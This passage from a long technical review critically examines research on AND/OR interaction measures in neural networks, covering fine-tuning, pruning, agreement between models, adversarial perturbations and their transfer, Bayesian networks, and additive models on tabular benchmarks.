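Zhang and colleagues tracked interactions while fine-tuning Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on data covering emotions, legal reasoning and general instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The interactions that disappeared were mainly high-order, and most were gone within about 1,000 steps. Almost none of them also occurred in a second language model. For the interactions that survived throughout, usually more than half of the effect was shared with the second model.

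After this short stage, the models gained many new high-order interactions while the gap between training and test loss grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly removes noise and rarely adds reliable interactions. They suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

Their definitions make this result more likely. An interaction counts as preserved only if it is salient at every checkpoint. If it falls below the threshold once and then returns, it counts as new. High-order interactions that fluctuate around the threshold will therefore add to the "new" group even if the model hardly changes.

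The second language model is also a poor substitute for unseen data. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison model for Gemma-3 because they fine-tuned only one model on its data set. This implies that the other comparison models were fine-tuned on the same examples as the models they were compared with, so two models could share an interaction because both had overfitted in the same way.

### Pruning

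Pruning removes parameters from a trained network, so it changes the network directly instead of following it through training. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* measures which interactions survive, meaning that they remain salient with the same sign. It counts orders one to three as low and the rest as high. The first two rows of the table are for two image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, pruned by increasing amounts without retraining. The other two are for larger image classifiers and four language models, each with a single part removed:

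| Pruning | Low-order effect preserved | High-order effect preserved | Removed effect that cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, accuracy still about 92% | 82% | 30% | 96% |
| Heavier, accuracy down to about 10% | 10% | 1% | 75% |
| One part, little increase in test loss | 70% | 15% | 92% |
| One part, large increase in test loss | 40% | 10% | 80% |

Light pruning removed about 70% of the high-order effect without reducing accuracy, so the image classifiers did not need the removed interactions to classify complete images correctly. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, but it doesn't show that the interactions came from overfitting, because we might expect removing overfitted patterns to improve test accuracy.

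Another, simpler explanation is that pruning slightly changes the network's outputs, and the paper notes that small changes in outputs can greatly alter high-order interactions. Adding random noise of the same size as these changes to the original outputs and extracting the interactions again would test this without rerunning the network, but the paper does not report such a test.

The paper concludes that losing low-order interactions causes the drop in accuracy. But the interactions are a way of rewriting the network's outputs, so they must change greatly when accuracy falls to the level of guessing. Their loss is therefore another description of the drop rather than an explanation of it.

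### Changing the order directly

The closest thing to a controlled experiment on order and overfitting comes from Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. They added terms to the training loss that push image classifiers towards low-order or high-order interactions. The table gives the training loss, followed by the gap between training and test loss:

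| Version | CIFAR-10, AlexNet | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Tiny-ImageNet, AlexNet | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.093 / 0.384 | 0.059 / 0.396 | 0.188 / 1.66 | 0.226 / 1.75 |
| Normal | 0.004 / 0.580 | 0.002 / 0.507 | 0.016 / 2.76 | 0.006 / 2.98 |
| High-order | 0.004 / 0.761 | 0.002 / 0.614 | 0.027 / 2.88 | 0.011 / 3.35 |

The low-order networks have the smallest generalisation gaps, but they also fit their training data less closely, and many other restraints on training would have the same effect. Comparing the normal and high-order networks on CIFAR-10 is fairer because their training losses are equal. The high-order AlexNet's gap is 31% larger than the normal one's, and the high-order VGG-16's is 21% larger. This suggests that pushing a network towards high-order interactions can make it generalise worse.

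Deng and colleagues use "order" in a different sense. They measure the interaction between two units when m other units are visible, and call m the order. If two patches interact in the same way whatever else is visible, they form a single AND term of order two, but their interaction is equally strong at every m. So a network can be high-order by this measure without having many high-order AND terms.

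By this measure, Deng and colleagues find that throughout training, interactions are strong at small and large m and weak in between. Averaging over contexts explains at least some of this pattern. With 12 units, a pair has 252 possible contexts at m = 5 but only one at m = 0 and one at m = 10, so even random outputs would give interactions about 16 times weaker at m = 5 than at either extreme. The pattern does not contradict the two phases that Ren and colleagues report for AND and OR terms.

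The added losses change more than the order of the interactions a network learns. The high-order loss discourages confident predictions when at most half of the image is visible, while the low-order loss discourages reliance on the last 30% of patches. The networks may therefore differ mainly in how well they work when patches are missing, and training on partly hidden images is a common way to reduce overfitting. A fairer test would compare the low-order networks with normal ones trained on partly hidden images, and stop both at the same training loss.

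High-order interactions can also be useful. Deng and colleagues' high-order networks made more use of an object's overall layout, and on tabular data all the versions reached similar test accuracy. Some tasks require high-order terms, such as the parity of nine bits, which Paren's transformers learned with perfect test accuracy. A network that learned only low-order interactions would fail on new examples of such tasks.

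None of these studies reports training a network on new examples throughout, without repeating any. Such a run would better show whether the late return of medium- and high-order interactions depends on overfitting, because the network would have little opportunity to memorise individual examples. If these interactions still returned, overfitting could not be the main reason.

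## Whether different networks share the same interactions

The split-half test compared two networks with the same architecture. Zhang's group has also compared networks that differ in architecture and training data, and argues that different networks converge on the same interactions. If so, the interactions would be more than a way of rewriting one network's outputs.

For a given input and target output, the group counts an interaction as shared if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign in both. This is the same rule as in the split-half test. The effects can differ in size, so an interaction with an effect of 0.1 in one network and 2 in the other can count as shared.

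### Sixteen language models

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* compares selected pairs from 16 open models, ranging from BERT-large to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers took 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and masked ten words in each. For each pair, they chose a target word that both models ranked highly as the next word.

Shared interactions were a small minority, with averages of 2 to 22 per prompt, compared with 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions involved fewer words, had larger effects and mostly raised the target's score. The positive and negative effects of the unshared interactions largely cancelled out.

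The researchers also report that shared interactions supply 61% to 77% of the prediction score for the more advanced models. To calculate this, they sum the shared and unshared effects separately, take the absolute value of each total, and divide the shared total by the sum of both. Suppose a list has ten shared effects of 0.3, 39 unshared effects of 0.1 and 29 unshared effects of −0.1. The unshared effects mostly cancel, so the totals are 3 and 1. The measure therefore gives 75%, although the shared terms make up only 13% of the list and 31% of its total absolute effect.

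This measure can also be high by chance. If ten of 78 equally large effects with random signs were shared, it would average about a third. The reported figures are well above that, but the choice of target probably raises them. Both models give the target a high probability, so the effects tend to add up to a gain in both, and large positive effects will often match.

Some of the difference in cancellation comes from the lists' different lengths. If terms have random signs and equal sizes, the net effect of ten terms averages 25% of their total absolute effect, compared with 10% for 68 terms. The researchers suggest that unshared interactions behave like noise, but small differences between the models' outputs could produce such interactions without overfitting.

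Sharing was lower for BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and Falcon-7B, which the researchers take as a sign that better models converge. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to fill gaps in text rather than continue it, so predicting the next word is an unfair test of them. The low result for Falcon-7B, which was trained to continue text, is better evidence.

In their August 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues added two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In both pairs, the proportion of interactions that the models shared was highest at orders one and two. Zhang and colleagues draw no firm conclusions about orders eight to ten, where interactions were very rare.

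### Extracting interactions from several networks at once

Searching each network separately can hide real agreement, since even two searches of the same BERT model can return lists that overlap little more than random ones. Chen and colleagues therefore search all the networks together. They minimise

Σ_T max_i |I_i(T)| + α Σ_T Σ_i |I_i(T)|,

where I_i(T) is the effect of set T in network i, and α is between 0 and 1. The sums cover both AND and OR terms. The first part counts only the largest effect that any network has on a given set. If two networks each have an effect of 1 on the same set, the cost is 1 + 2α, but if the effects are on different sets, it is 2 + 2α. They also limit how far each network's division into AND and OR parts can depart from a common one.

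The objective therefore favours shared terms, as Chen and colleagues intended, because they consider shared interactions more trustworthy. When they raised α, which reduced the relative importance of the discount for sharing, the overlap fell.

The discount helps the search choose consistently among lists that fit equally well, but it can also make different networks look alike. Suppose network A outputs 1 when two words are both visible and 0 otherwise, while network B adds 1 for each visible word. Only A needs an interaction. However, B's outputs (0, 1, 1 and 2) also equal the sum of an AND effect of 1 and an OR effect of 1. This description has the same total effect as two single-word terms, but its AND term can be shared with A. Sharing lowers the joint penalty from 3 + 3α to 2 + 3α, so the search reports a shared AND interaction even though the words contribute independently in B.

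For one film-review sentence, joint extraction found 25 shared interactions among the top 50 for BERT-base and BERT-large, while separate extraction found 16. The networks and their outputs were the same in both cases, so the nine additional shared interactions came from the extraction method. Joint extraction also found more sharing between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and between two image networks trained to recognise the digit 3. In all three pairs, low-order interactions were shared more often than high-order ones.

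The June 2026 study minimises each model's total effect separately, so its objective does not reward sharing. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they extracted shared interactions by following Chen and colleagues, which suggests that they extracted them from the models jointly. If so, the high sharing in their two model pairs is partly a product of the objective. They refer to the same procedure for the split-half test, so the same concern applies there.

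### How much overlap to expect by chance

In 2023, Li and Zhang tested whether two networks have more salient interactions in common than expected by chance. In the first network, they counted an interaction as salient if its effect was above 5% of the largest. As they raised this threshold from 5% to 30% for the second network, the fraction of its salient interactions that were also salient in the first rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. For random sets, the fraction was usually below 0.05.

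Their random sets could include interactions of any order, although salient interactions tend to be of low order. Ten units have 2,046 possible AND and OR terms, but only 110 of these are of order one or two. If two networks each have 40 salient terms chosen at random from these 110, they will share about 15 before we check whether the signs match.

The table applies this calculation to two of the comparisons above. For the June study it assumes lists of 80 terms, close to the reported totals, and random signs. The proportions of low-order terms (orders one and two) are invented for illustration:

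| Comparison | Reported shared terms | Chance, ignoring order | Chance, keeping order |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, about 80 terms per model | 2–22 | 1.6 | 3 if a quarter are low-order, 8 if half are |
| Chen and colleagues, 50 terms per model, separate extraction | 16 | 1.2 | 6 if half are low-order, 23 if all are |

The highest averages in the June study are well above what order alone would produce under these assumptions, but the lowest are not. The 16 terms shared by the two BERT models could be strong evidence of agreement or no evidence of it, depending on how many of the top 50 were low-order.

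Researchers could measure the right chance level without running the networks again, by randomly swapping the names of the input units in one network's list and recounting the overlap. This keeps the order, size and sign of every effect but breaks its connection to particular words. A stricter test would also leave the single-word effects in place and check whether the same pairs recur more often than the importance of their words would predict. This matters because two models that both rely on "never" would tend to share pairs containing it, even if they combined it with other words in different ways.

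The comparison also needs a reference point for high similarity. Even a lightly pruned copy of an image classifier kept only about 30% of the original's high-order effect, so two separately trained networks that share a third of that effect might be about as similar as this measure can show.

*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* also provides evidence that shared interactions matter to performance, by comparing networks with reference networks trained on unseen examples. Removing a part whose loss hardly changed test loss eliminated about 10% of the effect shared with the reference network, compared with about 30% of the low-order effect overall. For parts whose removal greatly increased test loss, the figures were 35% and 60%. Shared interactions therefore survive pruning better than low-order ones in general, perhaps partly because they are larger and less likely to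 fall below the threshold.

### One dictionary for many inputs

The group also looks for interactions that recur across inputs to the same network. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 50 photographs of faces with glasses from the CelebA data set, and PointNet on 100 motorbikes from the ShapeNet data set. They divided each face into nine parts, such as the nose and mouth, and used the same nine motorbike parts as in their exhaustive counts. For each network, they made a "dictionary" of the 100 interactions that were salient in the most inputs. On average, the dictionary covered 83.0% of an input's salient interactions for the faces and 68.7% for the motorbikes.

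Nine units have 1,022 possible AND and OR terms, so a dictionary of 100 random terms would cover about 10% of the salient terms. But the researchers do not mention testing their dictionary on new inputs, and choosing the most frequent terms from the same inputs raises the chance level. If each input had 40 salient terms chosen at random, a dictionary of the 100 most frequent terms would cover about 23% of them for 50 faces and 19% for 100 motorbikes.

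Order has a much larger effect. Only 90 of the 1,022 terms are of order one or two, so the dictionary can hold all of them and ten more. If 82% of the salient terms for each face were low-order, the dictionary would cover about 83% of the salient terms, even if the specific low-order terms varied at random from face to face. For the motorbikes, a low-order share of about 67% would be enough to match the reported figure. Zhang and colleagues do not report these shares for the two data sets, so their coverage figures may show only that most salient interactions involve one or two parts.

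In 2023, Li and Zhang found that dictionaries of 30 to 100 terms usually covered more than 60% to 80% of salient interactions. Coverage was lower after training on wrong labels, but interaction order could still explain this, since wrong labels could also lead networks to use more high-order interactions.

Their results on signs are more convincing. For each interaction, they took the inputs where it was salient and calculated the share of its effects that had the more common sign. The average share, weighted towards frequent interactions, was usually above 80%. If signs were random, the expected share would be 69% for an interaction that was salient in five inputs and 54% for one that was salient in 100. Frequent interactions therefore seem to affect the output in a consistent direction, which low order alone would not explain.

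These tests only work if the parts of an input mean the same thing in every input. The left eye can be the same unit in every face, but the third word of a sentence has no fixed role. The results therefore don't show that a language model reuses a small set of interactions across different sentences.

### Shared training and shared tasks

Agreement between networks is stronger evidence of convergence if they learned independently, but language models learn from overlapping web text, and some also learn from the output of other models. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by further training a Llama model on answers from its R1 model, and Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text generated by other language models.

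The June study treats LLaMA and DeepSeek as different families when it argues that shared lineage is unlikely to explain all the similarity, but this overstates how independent the two are. The two pairs in the August study are more independent because the models in each pair started from different weights, though their training text probably still overlaps.

Even independent networks would share interactions if they had learned the same task well. For example, any system that scores "never fails" as praise but "never" and "fails" alone as criticism must have a positive AND interaction between the two words, however it computes those scores.

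Heavily masked sentences often have no clearly correct score, so agreement on them is harder to attribute to the task, though it could still come from similar ways of handling missing words. A simple control would be to extract interactions from a model that predicts the next word by counting short word sequences in a large body of text. If this model shared as many interactions with Qwen as Llama does, the sharing would mostly reflect regularities in the text.

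Researchers who compare networks' internal representations face a similar problem and have developed controls for it. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) used pairs of random networks as the baseline and found that correcting for the structure of the inputs helped distinguish trained pairs from random ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) searched for matching neurons in different language models. It repeated the search with untrained networks, and also after shuffling the inputs so that the two models' activations no longer corresponded. Shuffling left only about 20 to 100 matches.

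Such controls can change the conclusion. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined reports that networks develop more similar representations as they grow. They found that wider networks can score as more similar by chance, and that deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. When they set the zero point using shuffled inputs, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed on which inputs were close neighbours, even when one processed images and the other text.

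## What adversarial perturbations reveal about high-order interactions

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. These attacks act on complete inputs, where every AND term is active. A high-order term can add almost nothing to R² over half-masked inputs and still determine the output on the complete input. If attacks work by changing high-order terms, a list that omits those terms can't explain why they succeed.

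High-order interactions might be more sensitive to small perturbations than low-order ones. Suppose an output is the product of ten values that all equal 1. With a baseline of zero, this output is a single AND term of order ten. Lowering each value by 5% lowers the output by about 40%, but lowers a term of order one by only 5%.

An adversarial attack can succeed without any interactions between pixels. If small changes to 1,000 pixels each lower a score by 0.01 and their effects add, the score falls by 10. In an early explanation along these lines, Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly. The existence of attacks is therefore not evidence for high-order interactions, and researchers have to measure what an attack changes.

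Zhang's group published the main measurements between 2020 and 2025. In most of them, as in the overfitting experiments described earlier, "order" means the number of other units visible around a pair, not the number of units in an AND term.

### The multi-order interaction

Take two units i and j, and a set S of other units that are visible. The joint effect of the pair in that context is

Δ(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S).

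The multi-order interaction I^(m)(i,j) averages this joint effect over all sets S of m units, where m ranges from 0 to n − 2.

The matching identity connects the two definitions. Δ(i,j,S) equals the sum of the AND effects of all sets that contain i, j and any number of units from S. An AND over k units, including i and j, therefore counts towards I^(m)(i,j) in a fraction C(m,k−2)/C(n−2,k−2) of the contexts. An OR over k units counts negatively, and only in contexts where its other k − 2 units are all masked. The table shows what single terms of size 1 contribute when there are ten units:

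| Term containing i and j | m = 0 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND over two units | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND over three units | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND over six units | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| OR over two units | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| OR over three units | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| OR over six units | −1 | −0.01 | 0 |

An AND over three units is strongest at the highest m, while an OR over six units is strongest at the lowest. I^(0) is the pair's own AND effect if the whole output is written in AND terms, and I^(n−2) is the pair's own OR effect with the sign reversed if it is written in OR terms. The lowest and highest m can therefore both describe terms of order two.

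### The representation bottleneck

In *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), Deng, Ren and colleagues measured the average absolute value of I^(m) in image classifiers and in small networks for tabular data. This average was high when m was below about 0.1n or above about 0.9n, and low near 0.5n. They called this U-shaped pattern a representation bottleneck and concluded that networks have difficulty learning interactions of medium complexity. In 2025, Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in five vision transformers, five networks for three-dimensional objects and four language models, including BERT.

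The 2021 paper reports both strong interactions at the right-hand, high-order end of the U and high-order AND effects close to zero for the same kinds of network, though these findings seem to conflict. In five-layer networks trained on census and television-news data, most AND effects were near zero.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose every pair among ten units has an AND effect of −1, every triple has 0.25, and there are no larger interactions. A pair forms one triple with each of the m other units present, so I^(m) is −1 + 0.25m. This equals −1 at m = 0, 0 at m = 4 and 1 at m = 8, so its absolute value is high at both ends and zero in the middle, even though the function has no AND term above order three.

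Averaging over contexts also weakens the middle of the curve, as noted earlier, and Deng and colleagues build their theoretical explanation on this. They split each training update into parts for the different orders. If the gradients from different contexts are independent and average to zero, the part for order m has a typical size proportional to

(n − 1 − m) / √C(n−2, m).

The denominator is largest near the middle, where there are the most contexts to average over.

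The formula predicts far too deep a dip when n is the actual number of image units. The researchers divided images into a 16 × 16 grid, so n is 256, and the predicted value at m = 127 is about 10^−38 of the value at m = 0. They therefore replace n with a much smaller number when they compare the formula with measured curves, arguing that networks learn redundant features. This number is adjustable, so the curve's close match to the data is weaker support than it appears. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because two contexts that differ by a single patch should produce similar gradients.

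The U-shape also does not show that networks are unable to use medium-sized contexts. When Deng and colleagues added a training loss that rewards middle-order interactions, VGG-16 reached 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.5% after normal training. The drop was larger for AlexNet, from 88.5% to 86.7%.

### What an attack changes among input units

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared the multi-order interactions of clean and attacked images in six ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-18, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They also tested a network for three-dimensional objects. The value function was the log probability of the correct class. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 32/255 of its range, and the researchers adjusted them to have similar effects on the network's scores.

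In ResNet-18, the average interaction of order m = 0.95n fell from 0.01 on clean images to −0.059 on attacked ones, while interactions of order below 0.5n fell only slightly. High-order interactions supporting the wrong class rose. The researchers conclude that attacks mainly affect high-order interactions.

This result depends on less information than it seems to. Unlike the bottleneck study, it averages interactions with their signs, and the average over all pairs is simply

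v̄(m+2) − 2v̄(m+1) + v̄(m),

where v̄(k) is the average output with k units visible. This is the same quantity that the 2026 sparsity theorem limits in its smoothness criterion. So the finding is that the average score of an attacked image bends downwards when nearly all of the image is visible. It does not identify which patches interact, and positive and negative effects can cancel.

The bend is still evidence against a purely additive attack. If the attack subtracted a fixed amount for each visible patch, it would not change this quantity at any m. If it changed only pair effects, the change would be the same at every m. If it also changed triple effects, the change would be linear in m. A small change over the lower half and a large one near the end therefore suggests that the attack changes terms above order three.

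Masking complicates this interpretation, because hiding a patch also hides the perturbation on it. With 5% of the patches visible, 95% of the attack is missing. A heavily masked image also gives the network little to recognise, so the attack can remove little correct evidence. Ren and colleagues argue similarly, on theoretical grounds, that high-order interactions are affected more because their contexts contain more perturbed pixels. The measurement itself therefore produces some concentration at high m. A cleaner test would keep the whole image visible and remove only parts of the perturbation.

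Another experiment removed scattered pixels from attacked images and filled the gaps with the average of the surrounding pixels. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that this corrected, compared with masking one square that covered a quarter of the image:

| Network, normally trained | One square masked | 10% of pixels | 20% of pixels | 30% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.1 | 19.6 | 35.6 | 44.1 |
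| ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 28.5 | 45.5 | 52.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 11.3 | 27.2 | 46.2 | 56.4 |

Ren and colleagues attribute the corrections to the loss of high-order interactions, since random deletion is likely to remove at least one pixel from a large set. But replacing a pixel with the average of its neighbours also smooths away the perturbation, which would weaken even an additive attack. The researchers also stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so many of these images were probably close to being classified correctly.

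#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses attacked examples to make a network more robust. Ren and colleagues found that attacks on networks trained this way still reduced high-order interactions, but low and middle orders accounted for more of the total effect than in normal networks.

To explain the difference, they measured how consistent a pair's joint effect is across contexts by dividing the absolute value of the average effect by the average absolute effect. The ratio is 1 if the pair always pushes the score in the same direction, and near 0 if positive and negative effects cancel. Adversarially trained networks had higher ratios, especially at low orders. The researchers suggest that local features in these networks point more clearly to one class, which makes it hard for an attack to combine parts of a peacock into evidence for a bicycle.

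The same ratio would help interpret the representation bottleneck. If pairs had large but inconsistent effects in medium-sized contexts, the average would be small even though the network responded strongly to the pairs. Reporting the average absolute effect next to the U-shaped curve would show whether middle-order effects are weak or cancel out in the average.

#### Training networks to favour certain orders

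A more direct approach changes the interactions first and attacks the network afterwards. Deng and colleagues did this in 2025 with small networks for tabular data, using the same kind of added losses as in their tests of overfitting. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent:

| Version | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | TV news, 5 layers | TV news, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
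| Low-order | 42.4 | 44.7 | 29.8 | 28.9 |
| Normal | 38.2 | 39.3 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| Middle-order | 15.9 | 18.1 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| High-order | 7.3 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 20.6 |

The ranking is the same in all four columns, and the differences are very large for the census data. This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies that order and vulnerability are related, though "order" here again means the size of the context.

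The added losses may also affect robustness by changing a network's overall sensitivity to its inputs. The low-order loss discourages reliance on the last 30% of the features, so it probably makes a network less sensitive to those features, including to small changes in their values. The middle-order loss instead rewards predictions based on how the output changes as more features appear, which could make a network easier to attack regardless of the order of its interactions. Comparing networks with the same overall sensitivity to small input changes would help separate the two explanations.

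### Bayesian networks and high-order AND terms

*Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng et al., 2023) returns to AND interactions. A Bayesian neural network stores a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. It makes a prediction by sampling several sets of weights and averaging the resulting output probabilities. The paper studies the common "mean-field" type, in which each weight varies independently.

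The theoretical argument starts from the claim that random variation in the weights has nearly the same effect as noise in the inputs and early layers. The researchers checked this claim on four networks. In the next steps of the argument, such noise disturbs high-order terms more than low-order ones, and training gives less weight to the high-order terms because the noise makes them less reliable.

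For the simplest kind of order-k term, the variance caused by the noise is the squared effect multiplied by

(1 + (σ/τ)²)^k − 1,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ is the distance between an input value and its baseline. Ren and colleagues describe this as exponential growth, but for small noise it is almost proportional to k. If σ is a tenth of τ, the factor is 0.010 at order one and 0.105 at order ten. In their experiments the variance did grow exponentially. The AND formula's amplification of errors, discussed earlier, would explain that better than this theorem does.

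The researchers compared Bayesian and standard networks on images of digits, small photographs and two tabular data sets. In one comparison, they fixed a Bayesian network's weights at their average values. In another, they added random variation to a standard network's weights, and in a third, they trained both types separately to the same training accuracy. The Bayesian networks had much weaker high-order AND effects in every comparison.

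Averaging could produce this result even if the networks learned the same things. Each Bayesian output was the mean over ten sampled networks, which smooths out the individual irregularities that high-order AND effects are very sensitive to. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained standard networks would be a useful control. If their high-order effects fell by as much, the result would support the view that many of these effects are noise, but it would not show that Bayesian training avoids complex interactions.

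### Interactions inside the perturbation

Some of the group's research on attacks concerns interactions among parts of the perturbation, not parts of the input. "Masking" a unit then means restoring its original pixels, so the baseline is the clean image instead of a grey or blank one.

Interactions among input units can differ greatly from interactions among perturbation units for the same function. In the product of ten values, the input units form a single AND term of order ten. If the perturbation units are the 5% reductions of each value, their individual effects lower the output by 0.5 in total. Their pairwise interactions raise it by 0.11, and all higher orders together change it by less than 0.02. A small perturbation can therefore act almost additively even when it damages a high-order interaction among inputs.

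#### Attacks that transfer

An adversarial perturbation designed for one network, the source, transfers if it also fools another. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) proposed that perturbations with strong positive interactions among their parts transfer less well because they fit the source network too closely.

They measured the average interaction over all pairs of perturbation units, which needs only a few kinds of output:

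[1/(n − 1)] × average over i of [v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v({i}) + v(∅)].

Here v is the margin by which the best wrong class beats the correct one, and N is the complete perturbation. The formula compares what each part of the perturbation adds to v when it is applied last with what it adds when it is applied first. It combines interactions of all orders into one number, so it cannot show whether high-order ones are responsible.

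Wang and colleagues generated perturbations of equal size with many attack settings, using two ResNets and two DenseNets. Perturbations from settings that produced larger interactions on the source network transferred less well to the target. Penalising interactions during the attack raised the success rate from 37.6% to 63.0% with DenseNet-201 as the source and Inception-v4 as the target.

When the source was a group of three networks, the penalty raised the attack success rate against Inception-v4 from 60.5% to 78.0%. But against ResNet-152, which belonged to the source group, the rate fell from 99.9% to 94.1%. One would expect both changes if the penalty makes a perturbation less specialised to its source.

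#### Twelve methods and one approximation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* that twelve existing techniques all work by reducing these interactions. The techniques include adding noise to the image, averaging gradients over successive steps and attacking an adversarially trained source. For eight of them, they derive a mathematical comparison with an ordinary attack under simplifying assumptions. Some of their other arguments are looser. For example, they liken two methods to dropout, and for another they say a shallower network is very likely to have smaller interactions.

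The proofs approximate the loss by a quadratic function near the clean image. They also assume that the perturbation hardly changes which hidden units are active, and they ignore the steps that limit the size of the perturbation. Under the quadratic approximation, the sum of the pairwise interactions is

δᵀHδ,

where δ is the perturbation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Here the sum also includes a term for each unit with itself. This expression is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the perturbation, so penalising interactions amounts to looking for a direction in which the loss rises without speeding up.

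This makes the interaction account hard to distinguish from a rival explanation, that perturbations transfer well when they lie in flat regions of the loss. One of the twelve methods searches for such regions. Wang and colleagues also cite other researchers who linked transfer to the networks' capacity and to how closely their gradients align. The reduction in interactions that the methods share is compatible with all of these explanations, so it does not show which factor causes the improvement in transfer.

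Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation for why some perturbations transfer better. Networks usually agree on the correct class but often disagree on the second most likely one. If the source network ranks "dog" second for a picture of a cat, an attack that pushes the picture towards "dog" may fail on a network that ranks "horse" second. Perturbations should therefore transfer better from a source network that spreads its remaining probability more evenly over similar classes. Under the paper's assumptions, such a network also produces smaller interactions, so the smaller interactions could be a by-product of this more even spread.

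The paper also states that high-order interactions make up most of an attack's effect and transfer less well than low-order ones. Its quadratic approximation cannot support this claim, because in a quadratic function two perturbation units have the same joint effect whatever other units are present. The multi-order interaction is therefore equal at every m, and there are no AND terms above order two. Testing the claim would require comparing how well perturbations transfer when they have the same curvature but different higher-order interactions.

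## How well additive and pairwise models match deep networks on tabular data

The training losses that Deng and colleagues added encourage a network to use lower- or higher-order interactions but don't force it to. A stricter test is to forbid interactions among three or more inputs and measure how much accuracy falls. If the restricted model predicts as well as an unrestricted deep network, the task doesn't need those interactions. This test is easiest to run on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a feature, such as age. Researchers have compared restricted and unrestricted models for years, mostly because they wanted models that people can understand.

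### Models with a cap on order

A generalized additive model, or GAM, predicts with a sum of functions of single features:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d).

Each function in an additive model can have any shape, so the predicted risk may fall with age and then rise, but the effect of age cannot depend on blood pressure. A GA²M also includes functions of two features, f_ij(x_i, x_j). *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) describes both models as shortened versions of the functional ANOVA, which writes a function as a sum of components, one for each subset of the features. In classification, the sum usually gives the log odds, so the model is additive or pairwise only on that scale.

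*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) outlines the algorithm behind the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used GA²M. The algorithm cycles through the features many times. For each feature, it fits a shallow decision tree to the remaining errors and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's function. It repeats this on random samples of the rows and averages the results. A procedure called FAST then estimates how much each pair of features would reduce the remaining error, and the EBM adds functions only for the pairs with the largest estimated reductions.

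Later, *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gave each feature its own small neural network and added up the outputs. These models were about as accurate as the best GAMs of the time and more accurate than logistic regression or shallow trees. In *NODE-GAM*, Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021) used decision trees with soft splits, which gradient descent can train, and limited each tree to one feature or, in the GA²M version, two. They report better accuracy than other GAMs on large data sets.

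Searching beyond pairs is much harder, since 30 features form 435 pairs but 4,060 triples. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) adds a few higher-order terms, using a partly trained neural network to find candidates. It also assumes heredity, which in its strict form allows a triple only if all three of its pairs are already in the model. With ten pairs selected, at most ten triples qualify. This assumption resembles the hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found in language models, and relying on either would miss a parity of three features, which has no lower-order terms.

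### Ratings on TabArena

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark, provides the broadest comparison. It uses 51 data sets selected from 1,053, with 38 for classification and 13 for regression. It runs most models with default settings and 200 random alternatives, then combines the best settings into a weighted ensemble. Models receive Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means an expected ten wins for every loss. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings is fixed at 1,000.

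Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that copied the official leaderboard on 10 June 2026, includes a rating for EBMs. The table shows tuned ensembles, except for TabPFN-3, which needs no tuning. The last column follows from the ratings:

| Model | Type | Highest order allowed | Elo | Comparisons an EBM should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | linear | 1 | 962 | 86% |
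| Random forest | trees | no fixed cap | 1,171 | 64% |
| EBM | additive, with pairs | 2 | 1,272 | – |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | no fixed cap | 1,375 | 36% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | no fixed cap | 1,417 | 30% |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | no fixed cap | 1,433 | 28% |
| TabM | deep network | no fixed cap | 1,447 | 27% |
| RealMLP | deep network | no fixed cap | 1,513 | 20% |
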